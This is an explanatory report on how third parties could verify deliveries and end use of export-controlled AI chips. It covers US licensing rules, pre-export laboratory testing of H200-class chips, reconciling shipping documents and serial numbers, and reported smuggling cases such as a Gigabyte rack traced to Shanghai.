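# Third-party verification of AI chip deliveries and end use

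## What does it mean to verify a delivery of AI chips, and who can do it?

Third-party verification of AI chip deliveries means that an organisation other than the seller, the buyer or a government checks a shipment of advanced processors and certifies what it finds. Companies use these processors, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to train and run large AI models. The verifier may be a testing laboratory, an inspection company or an auditing firm. SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV are well-known companies that inspect many other kinds of goods. Demand for verifying AI chips comes mostly from governments. The United States restricts who may receive the most capable chips, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that more than 100,000 advanced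 AI chips probably reached China illegally in 2024.

### What a licence permits

The reasons for the restrictions are largely military. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November, a hostile state could use large clusters of these chips to train and run models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports and enforces export controls, sharply widened its controls on AI chips in October 2022. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, who will hold it and what they will do with it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

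A licence permits the export of a stated quantity of stated items to named parties at a named destination, often on conditions. The licence and its annexes are usually the approved list that a verifier checks against. BIS reviews most applications involving China and other countries under a US arms embargo with a "presumption of denial", which the applicant has to overcome. Since 19 November 2026 the same chips also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

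US export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the country, so a resale inside Malaysia or a shipment from Singapore to a third country falls under US law much as the original export did. BIS can detain cargo at a port, visit a foreign recipient and impose civil penalties. The Department of Justice prosecutes deliberate violations.

### One chip from the foundry to the data centre

Suppose Nvidia has designed a chip that will end up in a Malaysian data centre. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, fabricates the silicon. A packaging company then joins it to its memory and tests it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checking procedures for foundries and packagers even at this early stage, and foundries must send the bureau quarterly reports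 on some of the designers they serve. These records concern the company that ordered the chip and contain nothing about the Malaysian data centre.

The finished chip has a serial number. Advanced AI chips also hold a secret cryptographic key that lets each one prove its identity over a network, a process called attestation. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE then mounts the chip in a server that has its own serial number. After that, the label on the case gives only a server's serial number, so an inspector has to open the machine or query it electronically to learn which chips are inside.

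Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy from the chip designer, some from the server builder and some through a distributor and a reseller. A few large companies, chiefly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, dominate distribution and rarely sell to the final customer. The resellers that buy from them are numerous, mostly small and spread across the world. On the longest route, our chip changes owner four times, going from Nvidia to the server builder, then to the distributor, the reseller and the data centre. Every sale produces a purchase order and an invoice, but only the buyer and seller are certain to have copies.

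If the server leaves from the United States, the exporter must first file the shipment's details electronically with the government. The system returns a transaction number as proof, and BIS and the customs service can consult the filing afterwards. The carrier issues an air waybill or bill of lading and generates tracking data on the way. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia has no such filing, although US rules still apply to it.

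At the destination, warehouse staff write a receiving report, and technicians install the server in a rack. Few official records cover what happens after that. BIS knows from licence applications and export filings how many chips a customer has received in total, but not what is in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Members of its Data Center Validated End User programme, which gave pre-approved sites easier access to chips, did have to keep such logs and report twice a year. The November rule removed that authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

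Legal responsibility weakens along the same route. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the goods unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them to a place, holder or use that BIS has not authorised. BIS interprets "knowledge" broadly. An exporter must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and it may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to stop customers from discussing what they plan to do with the goods. The reseller is also liable under US law, but enforcing that law against a small foreign company generally requires its government's cooperation.

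### Five claims, five kinds of evidence

Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into location, user and use. For a delivery, it helps to add two more distinctions, because a chip's technical specification is separate from its location, and a chip that arrived in March may be gone by June. People often treat the resulting five claims as one when they call a shipment "verified".

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | When a verifier can collect it | How it commonly fails |
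|---|---|---|---|
| The item meets its specification | Laboratory measurements of computing power and of memory and interconnect bandwidth | Before export | The tested sample differs from the rest of the batch |
| The listed items arrived | Counts and serial numbers at the site, compared with the licence, invoice and waybill | On delivery | False labels, forged papers |
| They are still there | Repeat inspections, short-notice requests to hand in a chip, timed replies from running chips | After installation | Removal between visits, dummy servers |
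| The holder is who it says it is | Company registers, ownership records, government lists of restricted parties | Mostly before the sale | Front companies, invented customers |
| The use is permitted | Computing logs, billing records, identities of remote customers | While the chips are running | Hidden customers, plausible but false declarations |

A shipment can contain genuine AI chips even if the seller or buyer lies about what is in the boxes or where they are going. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that it accuses of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to the charges, the network used buyers who posed as the real customers, had the chips sent to warehouses in the United States, replaced the maker's labels with those of an invented brand and declared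 the goods as "adapters". The chips were genuine, so a laboratory could have tested them and found nothing wrong.

In two other cases that Morrison Foerster summarises, the alleged deception was about who would hold the chips. Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no real business in chips, drew up fake contracts so that its orders appeared to be for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. They accuse the owners of ALX Solutions of naming freight forwarders, which only move goods for others, as the final recipients. ALX, a Californian company, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips concerned. It received money from companies that appeared nowhere on the shipping documents, and it failed a BIS check in Singapore. A verifier who only counts servers would miss the telling evidence in these cases, which came from payment records and company registers.

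Confirming that chips arrived takes different evidence from confirming that they are still there. One promising tool is delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times its signed reply; the shorter the delay, the closer the chip must be. This works only when the chip is running and connected, so it can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. A count at the receiving dock doesn't require the chips to be running, but it only confirms that they were there that day. Federal prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with Super Micro had used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China, which would defeat a count that relied on labels.

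Permitted use is the hardest of the five to certify, because a chip in the right building, held by the right company, can still be used by somebody else. Data centres rent out computing power over the internet, including to customers on other continents. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the centre starts selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The usual evidence of use is a declaration by the buyer, which NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), a discussion of export compliance audits, classes as a self-representation. Anyone planning to divert chips would sign one, so an auditor needs corroboration from elsewhere.

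Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods by how reliably each would detect violations by smugglers, shell companies and state-linked buyers. On-site inspection, short-notice return requests and delay-based checks, which all verify location, are rated "high". No method for checking users or uses is rated above "medium", and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business is rated "low". The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, not trial results, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Someone can find and count chips, whereas evidence of who owns them and what they are used for comes mostly from documents supplied by the people under suspicion.

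### Who does the checking

Quality assurance classifies checks by who makes them. The seller makes first-party checks on its own goods or customers, the buyer makes second-party checks, and an organisation independent of both makes third-party checks. Governments also make checks.

Sellers currently do most of the checking. Before a sale, exporters look into a customer's identity, ownership and business, which is known as a know-your-customer (KYC) check. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must also install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covers more than 100,000 processors and lets Nvidia confirm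 their identity and location when BIS inspects, and the company also plans physical visits after delivery. A manufacturer has better technical access to its own chips than any outsider, but it also earns its money from the customers it would be reporting.

A buyer's own check is less reliable for AI chips than for ordinary goods. A grain importer who weighs a cargo has reason to complain if it is short, so buyer and seller check each other. In a diversion scheme, the buyer wants to hide where the chips go, and sometimes the seller's staff do too. The buyer's receiving reports and inventory lists are still useful, but the verifier has to verify them as well. The same problem arises when a data centre checks its own cloud customers.

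Governments can refuse the next licence, seize goods and prosecute, which no private firm can do, but they lack staff. BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which US officials visit a foreign recipient to confirm that it is genuine and that the goods are accounted for. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, and Grunewald notes that BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. He thinks BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

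This shortage is the main argument for third parties, who could provide more inspectors without adding civil servants. Their independence is a matter of degree, though, since somebody has to pay them. A third party may examine the hardware directly or only review somebody else's checks. An auditor who confirms that an exporter screened its customers according to BIS guidance has certified a procedure, so if the exporter's database missed a hidden owner, the audit usually will too.

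### The position in December 2026

US rules currently require a third-party check at one point. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, exporters can avoid the presumption of denial for H200-class chips bound for China or Macau only if, among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States confirms the technical specifications of each shipment before it leaves. BIS relies on the exporter's certifications and any checks of its own to establish who the buyer is and how the chips will be used. The laboratories may have little to do for now. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December) reported that Nvidia told investors in November it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

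No comparable requirement applies after export. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026 that there was no system for accrediting third-party auditors. Grunewald's plan to require importers to hire BIS-accredited firms to inspect deliveries was still a proposal.

Congress may change this through the Chip Security Act. According to the Congressional Budget Office (2026), the bill would make BIS require exporters to build security mechanisms into the AI chip supply chain, potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would accept periodic audits or inventories at the approved site, periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or location checks by timed signals. The audit clause does not specify who should conduct the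 audits, so independent inspectors could qualify, but an exporter might also comply by using software like Nvidia's and never hire an inspector. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act, reportedly with minimal changes, though Congress had yet to pass the package. The June text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to issue its final rule.

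## What does an independent laboratory certify before export?

The United States requires a laboratory test for some chips bound for China or Macau, which checks only whether the chips in a shipment meet their specification. The requirement is in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 15 January 2026, mostly in paragraph (dd)(3). If the chips are not tested, BIS reviews the licence application under a presumption of denial instead of case by case.

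The requirement covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau, so a chip bound for a Malaysian data centre needs no laboratory test. Chips sent to China directly from a factory abroad still face the presumption of denial. Exporters therefore have to bring foreign-made chips into the United States for testing, where the chips would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, according to Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*.

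### Which laboratories qualify

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do its testing in US customs territory (the fifty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico). No company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it. The laboratory may not hold a financial stake in the exporter, the recipient or any other party to the sale, and it may gain nothing from the export except its fee. It also needs the expertise to check the exporter's figures.

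SGS is Swiss and Bureau Veritas is French, so neither parent company qualifies under these conditions. A subsidiary with its own American headquarters might, because the bar on foreign control applies only to owners from Macau and the embargoed countries. BIS says in the preamble that laboratories must be "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers", but the binding text is narrower, and a laboratory that earned much of its income by testing Nvidia's other products could arguably comply with it. The text also forbids the laboratory to own part of the exporter but doesn't mention whether the exporter may own part of the laboratory.

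BIS does not accredit laboratories in advance or prescribe a testing standard. The exporter chooses a laboratory that meets the conditions and gives BIS its name and address. BIS can revoke the laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason" by publishing a notice or writing to an exporter. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it tells BIS it has chosen another qualified one. BIS does not have to approve the replacement first. The rule does not specify what happens to chips the disqualified laboratory has already passed.

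Testing can take place after BIS grants the licence. The applicant declares the chip's specifications, explains any changes to the model since its launch and commits to submitting the certificate before export. The laboratory later tests the chips and gives its certificate to the exporter, who files it through BIS's online licensing system. BIS can contact the laboratory to confirm a result, but the rule does not require laboratories to report failed tests. An exporter whose chips failed at one laboratory could try another, and BIS might never learn of the failure.

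### The four quantities

BIS names four figures that the laboratory must be able to confirm: total processing performance (TPP), total bandwidth of the DRAM (the chip's working memory), interconnect bandwidth and co-packaged DRAM capacity. The laboratory confirms that each figure is "at or below" the one in the licence application, so a chip that is slower than declared passes. The applicant must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but BIS does not list it among the figures for the laboratory to check.

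TPP describes how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, weighted by the precision of the numbers. The basic step in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the calculation as follows, with the rate in trillions per second:

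TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length of the numbers

An H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. That is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case only for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The table compares the H200 with AMD's MI325X and two newer Nvidia chips, using figures from National Law Review.

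| Chip | Approximate TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 257% |

These values come from manufacturers' claimed peak speeds, which a chip would reach only if all its arithmetic units were busy on every clock cycle. A laboratory can time a chip while it multiplies large matrices, the grids of numbers that make up AI models. The matrices should contain few zeros, because some chips can skip zeros and would appear faster than they are. Even a well-written test runs somewhat below the peak, so the result shows only that the peak is at least as high as the measured speed. To establish an upper limit, the laboratory would have to identify the design, for example through attestation, and multiply the number of arithmetic units by the chip's highest allowed clock speed.

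A speed test can catch the most obvious fraud, shipping newer chips as H200s, even though measured speed differs from peak speed. A B200 has more than twice the H200's TPP. If a sample sustained 1,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it could not be an H200, even if the measurement was rough. The MI325X is harder to judge, because its declared TPP is only 81 below the limit, a margin of less than 0.4 percent. No ordinary speed test is that precise, so the laboratory would have to rely on AMD's design data.

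Firmware, the control software built into a chip, could also slow the chip during the test, and a later update could restore its full speed. An exporter of ordinary H200s would have little reason to try this, since those chips are already well under the limit. The risk would be greater for a chip that a company had slowed down to qualify.

Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory. It often determines how quickly a chip can run a large model, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. 3DTested puts the H200's memory bandwidth at 4,800 GB/s, about 74 percent of the 6,500 GB/s limit for case-by-case review. BIS counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving some of the memory onto the circuit board. A laboratory can measure the bandwidth by timing copies of data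 blocks too large for the processor's internal caches. As with TPP, the measured rate will be somewhat below the theoretical one.

Memory tests also help to identify the chip. The H200 and its predecessor, the H100, have the same TPP, so an arithmetic test cannot distinguish them. The H200's memory is larger and faster.

Interconnect bandwidth is the combined rate, in both directions, at which a chip can exchange data with other devices. It matters most for training large models, because many chips share the work and constantly exchange results. BIS counts every input and output, including the connection to the host computer, but leaves out links to other chips in the same package. To measure it, a laboratory needs other chips or test equipment at the far end of the links and has to send data both ways at once. It also has to find and connect every port, or the measured total will be too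 low. A complete server may therefore be easier to test than loose modules, because the manufacturer has already connected the chips.

Co-packaged DRAM capacity is the amount of memory inside the chip's package, about 141 GB for the H200. It is probably the easiest of the four to check. Software can read the chip's reported memory capacity, then fill all of that memory with known data and read it back. This test would miss memory that the manufacturer installed but disabled, which an X-ray or a dismantled sample might reveal.

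The January rule sets no upper limit on interconnect bandwidth or memory capacity. For these, the laboratory confirms only that the exporter has not understated the figures.

### Testing a sample

The laboratory may test a "representative sampling" of a batch, which it chooses itself, instead of every chip. BIS allows this in its explanation of the rule, while the binding text requires only that a laboratory review every shipment. Sampling suits this kind of test because chips of one model share a design. Measuring a few therefore tells the laboratory a lot about the rest, provided that the shipment really contains one model.

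Someone who deliberately mixed B200s into a load of H200s would break the assumption that the sample represents the whole shipment. The main protection is the laboratory's right to pick the sample, because an exporter who chose it could hand over only genuine H200s. But BIS does not define a batch, set a sample size or require the whole shipment to be present when the laboratory chooses, so a technician could pick ten chips at random from one crate and learn nothing about the crates still in the exporter's warehouse.

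BIS does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the boxes after testing, so the certificate alone can't prove that the exported chips came from the tested batch. A laboratory could do both anyway, at little cost compared with the price of the chips.

### What the certificate leaves out

Flanagan and colleagues list nine certifications an applicant must make to obtain case-by-case review. One is the laboratory test, and the exporter supplies the others, including statements about customers, remote users and military use. The exporter also has to show that the total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. A laboratory can test a sample without counting the shipment, so its certificate doesn't help BIS check that ratio.

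A laboratory's certificate does not help BIS judge the buyer. The Commerce Department approved New Matrix, a company with a listed address in an industrial park near Beijing, to buy H200s. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that *The New York Times* found the building empty and that the park's property managers had no record of the company. Two analysts told the newspaper they suspected New Matrix was a front for firms associated with a private equity company under US restrictions. If New Matrix bought genuine H200s, a laboratory would have every reason to give them the same certificate as a shipment to Tencent.

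The laboratory finishes its work before the chips leave the United States, so its tests can't show whether they arrived or stayed at the approved site. The tests also can't show how the chips will be used, since an H200 has the same specifications whether it is used to recommend products to shoppers or to help design a weapon.

The binding text of the rule does not mention a security test, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the testing as a check on the product's "performance and security" when it announced the rule on 13 January. An exporter must describe the recipient's physical security, but the laboratory does not assess it. BIS also does not ask the laboratory to look for tampering or hidden functions in the chip.

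### Approvals and shipments

The US government has approved far more chips for China than exporters have shipped. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licensing records. They cover approvals for nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. The approvals included H200s and MI325Xs, but the total may also include less powerful models. Some licences may predate the laboratory requirement, which took effect on 15 January.

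Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the same committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he called the quantity "trivial". About ten Chinese firms had approval to buy H200s by then.

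China's own policy explains much of this. Flanagan and colleagues wrote in April that the Chinese government had reportedly told companies it would block H200 imports, with exceptions for users such as research institutions. Beijing relaxed this policy in the summer, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first reported deliveries, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* in Tom's Hardware. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them.

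James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the deliveries on 21 August as limited and put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Mast's records, which are the better source for what the US government approved, list 150,000 for Tencent. Nvidia has since stopped these sales. Given Beijing's import policy, the small number of shipments is not evidence that testing held exports back.

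Neither BIS nor the exporters appear to have publicly named any laboratory that has done the tests. Exporters must tell BIS which one they use, but BIS doesn't have to publish the name. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory by private letter, so outsiders might not learn of it. Mast disclosed buyers and quantities, and he needed a special legal power to release even those. Without the laboratories' names or reports, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how many chips a typical test covers or whether any shipment has failed.

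The November 2026 rule on remote access seems to have left the laboratory provisions unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended Part 748 of its regulations, which contains those provisions, but neither its summary of the rule nor the list of significant changes that Holland & Knight published on 1 December mentions laboratory testing. An exporter who applied in December 2026 for a licence to send H200s to Tencent would therefore most likely still need a laboratory's certificate under the January terms.

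## How is an arriving shipment matched to what was approved?

At the destination, a verifier compares the goods with the licence by tracing the documents that connect them. Accountants call this reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same thing and looking for an explanation of each difference. An accounts department does a simple version when it compares a purchase order, an invoice and a receiving report before paying a supplier. Because the buyer and seller may both be hiding a diversion, the verifier also needs records from people with no stake in the deal.

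| Document | Who writes it | What it supports | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS | Which items may go, how many, to whom and where | The applicant, by lying in the application |
| Purchase order | Buyer | What the buyer ordered | Buyer |
| Commercial invoice | Seller | What the seller charged for, and the price | Seller, often with the buyer's help |
| Electronic export filing and transaction number | Exporter or its freight forwarder | What the exporter declared to the US government before departure | Exporter, or a customer who lied to it |
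| Air waybill | Carrier or forwarder, from the shipper's details | That the carrier accepted a number of packages, of a stated weight, for a destination | Shipper, as to the contents |
| Carrier tracking | Carrier | When and where the carrier scanned each package | Someone inside the carrier |
| Warehouse receipt | Staff at the receiving site | What the staff unloaded | Buyer |
| Rack map | Data-centre operator | Where each server should be | Operator |
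| Inventory log | Operator | What is on site, with additions and removals | Operator |

### From the licence to the rack

The verifier starts with the licence because it sets the limit for every later quantity. The copy should come from BIS, since a buyer could edit a PDF. One licence can cover several shipments, so the verifier compares the purchase order and invoice with what remains of the approved quantity. The verifier also checks that the names match. If the licence names a data-centre operator and the invoice names a trading company, someone the licence doesn't cover may be buying the servers.

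The next document is the export filing, whose transaction number proves that someone filed but not that the details were true. Only government agencies can open the filing, so a dishonest exporter could show a private verifier a genuine number with an altered copy of the filing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS give accredited auditors secure access to these records. They also think language models could do much of the document review.

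The carrier's records are valuable because the carrier usually has no stake in where the chips end up. The carrier relies on the shipper to describe the goods, and *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites reports that smugglers relabelled chips as tea or toys. But a carrier charges by weight and can weigh the cargo itself, which can reveal a false label because a pallet of servers is much heavier than a pallet of tea.

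Price can also expose a false description. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan, a Chinese company, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis", according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. Its customs code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, about the price of a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. A storage chassis, which is a case for disk drives, costs a small fraction of that.

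Import records at the destination are another outside source. Bloomberg used them to show that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had reported seeing in its data centres, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*

Tracking ends at the delivery address, and the warehouse receipt, rack map and inventory log all come from the recipient. Even if they agree, that proves little, because one employee could write all three from the same spreadsheet. They are useful because they put the recipient on record about details a visitor can check, such as which rack holds the server with a particular serial number. Every item on the receipt should be on the rack map or in the storeroom, unless the log gives a reason for its removal.

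Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks "low" for effectiveness, since people can forge papers and hide behind complicated company structures. They expect the checks to work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. They would limit the checks mostly to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because a verifier can rarely see a small foreign reseller's books. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips, so checks limited in this way would miss much of it.

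### Chips, boards, servers and racks

Manufacturers also number hardware at levels other than the chip and the server. In a common design, eight chips sit on one large board that has its own identifying number. For the largest systems, the builder also numbers the rack. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a single rack holding 72 chips in 18 separately removable trays.

A correct count of servers or racks can still give the wrong number of chips. An inspector who counts 960 eight-chip servers would expect 7,680 chips, but if someone has removed the board that holds the chips from ten of them, there are only 7,600. A GB300 rack likewise keeps its serial number after half its trays are removed. Spare boards in a storeroom cause the opposite error, because they add chips to the site without adding servers.

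To link chips to servers, the verifier needs the builder's assembly record, which lists the chips in each server. It should get the record from the builder before the servers ship, because afterwards it might have to rely on the recipient's version. On site, inspectors can open or query a sample of servers and compare the chips' serial numbers with the list. Serial numbers are only a first screen, since people can copy labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming the match with attestation from a running chip.

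Some chip numbers will change for innocent reasons, such as the replacement of failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research computing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, a site with 7,680 chips would replace about 35 a year, which gives an inspector some idea of how many changed numbers to expect. The estimate is rough because it is based on only about five replacements a year, and newer chips may fail more or less often. Repairs should also leave records of returned parts and replacement deliveries.

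### An example with forty missing servers

Suppose BIS allows an exporter to send 1,000 B300 servers, each with eight chips, from the United States to a data centre in Malaysia. The warehouse receives 960. The buyer says the other 40 are delayed.

The shortfall is only four percent, but it amounts to 40 servers containing 320 chips. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* cites an April 2026 Reuters report that an eight-chip B300 server was selling for around $1 million on China's grey market. At that price, the 40 servers would be worth about $40 million.

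A genuine delay would leave traces in the other documents, so the verifier can test the buyer's explanation against them.

| Where the 40 servers seem to be | What the records show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At the factory | Waybill and tracking cover 960, and the seller has not charged for the rest or still has them in stock | Ordinary: keep 40 open on the licence |
| On the way | A separate waybill covers 40, with recent scans at an airport | Ordinary: agree a date and check again |
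| At customs | The customs authority confirms that it has them | Ordinary: wait for their release |
| At another address | The carrier delivered 1,000, but the warehouse receipt covers 960 | Visit both addresses |
| Nowhere | The seller charged for 1,000, but neither seller nor carrier can account for 40 | Visit the site and alert BIS |

The verifier should ask the seller directly for the 40 serial numbers and the carrier directly for the tracking data. It needs the serial numbers to check that the servers that eventually arrive are the same 40. Without this check, the buyer could sell the missing servers, order 40 more and show those to the inspector. The exporter would then have sent 1,040 servers on a licence for 1,000.

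Many other discrepancies are harmless. The waybill may list 500 crates for 1,000 servers because each crate holds two, a clerk may have swapped two digits in a serial number, or a few chips may have been replaced and have matching repair records. A visit is warranted if the same serial number appears twice, if servers on site appear on no shipping list, or if the buyer keeps changing its explanation for a delay. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector can sometimes spot a problem without a list, because the building is too small to hold the expected number of chips.

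An exact match can be suspicious too. If the site's log still lists all 7,680 original chip numbers after a year and shows no repairs, the operator may have copied the shipping list instead of recording what is in the racks.

### The Gigabyte rack

In November 2026 journalists used a serial number to trace a restricted rack from a Chinese loan filing back to its original sale. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the filing included its serial number. IBTimes UK reports that Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, had made the rack and that the model matched.

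Gigabyte at first refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack or when. On 29 November, two days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte announced that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample, with an export permit, according to Malaysiakini's *台厂技嘉喊冤“也是受害者”，大马再陷AI芯片转运疑云*. The permit probably came from Taiwan's government, because the United States did not generally require a licence for Malaysia at the time. If so, a verifier would have had no BIS licence to compare with the delivery.

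At a press conference on 30 November, Gigabyte said that the rack was never meant to reach Shanghai and that the company could not explain how it got there, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company did not name the customer. It said it requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and that it would stop supplying this customer if the customer had broken the agreement.

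The serial number identified the maker and model, and Gigabyte's sales records added the first buyer's country and an approximate date. Investigators who could demand the buyer's name would have had one company to question. But the number could not show who moved the rack, when, by what route, or whether the Malaysian customer had agreed to it.

Vincent Liu, Gigabyte's spokesman, also questioned whether the rack was in Shanghai at all. He argued in *伺服器遭轉賣上海？*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN, that a serial number in a document doesn't prove the machine is there and that someone might have forged the evidence. A borrower could indeed copy a number from a photograph or an invoice and pledge a rack it did not have. However, whoever prepared the filing had the number of a real GB300 rack that Gigabyte had shipped, so they had probably seen the rack or its papers. Diversion seems the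 likelier explanation, but someone would have to examine the rack to settle it. They would also have to count the chips, since the rack's serial number doesn't show whether all 72 are still inside.

The trace also depended on luck, because companies had disclosed only the equipment they pledged for loans. Shanghai Kezhan, which received the "storage chassis", listed 32 H200 servers at the same data centre without serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not trace them in the same way.

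### After the delivery

If a verifier had checked Gigabyte's rack when it arrived in Malaysia, the serial number, invoice and permit would probably all have matched. By November 2026, the same serial number was in a Shanghai loan filing. A match on arrival holds only for the day of the check, because the buyer can sell the servers a month later.

TechRadar describes another possible case, in which Runli, a Chinese reseller, advertised 80 B300 servers in October 2026. Runli said the servers were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong. The company WireScreen analysed Runli's advertisements and trade records but could not confirm that any restricted chips had shipped. If the servers exist, they too could have passed an inspection when they reached Malaysia.

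An inspector checking the chips later would need a current list of who holds which ones, and no such list exists. Server builders know their own customers, BIS has totals from licences and export filings, and customs authorities have import records. People in the server industry told UDN that it was unrealistic to expect builders to track a rack after selling it, and that Nvidia was best placed to do so. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records with the authorities, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). His government also acknowledges that it has no specific law against re-exporting the chips.

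### Proposals for a register

Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a report whenever more than 100 controlled items change owner or location in a transaction involving a foreign party or place. Whoever initiates the transaction would have a month to report it on a standard form, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. They argue that BIS could do this with its existing budget and legal powers.

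The threshold would spare small sellers some paperwork, but it would also let large resales go unreported. The proposal covers the export category for computers and other products that contain the chips. If BIS counted each server as one item, the buyer in the example could resell all 40 missing servers, with their 320 chips, without having to report it. Gigabyte's rack holds only 72 chips, so it would have fallen below the threshold even if BIS had counted every chip separately.

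Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS register of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS or an auditor could pick chips from it at random for short-notice return requests. The register would also make contradictions between two companies' reports easier to notice. Ideally it would include resales between foreign countries, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every reseller and government would cooperate.

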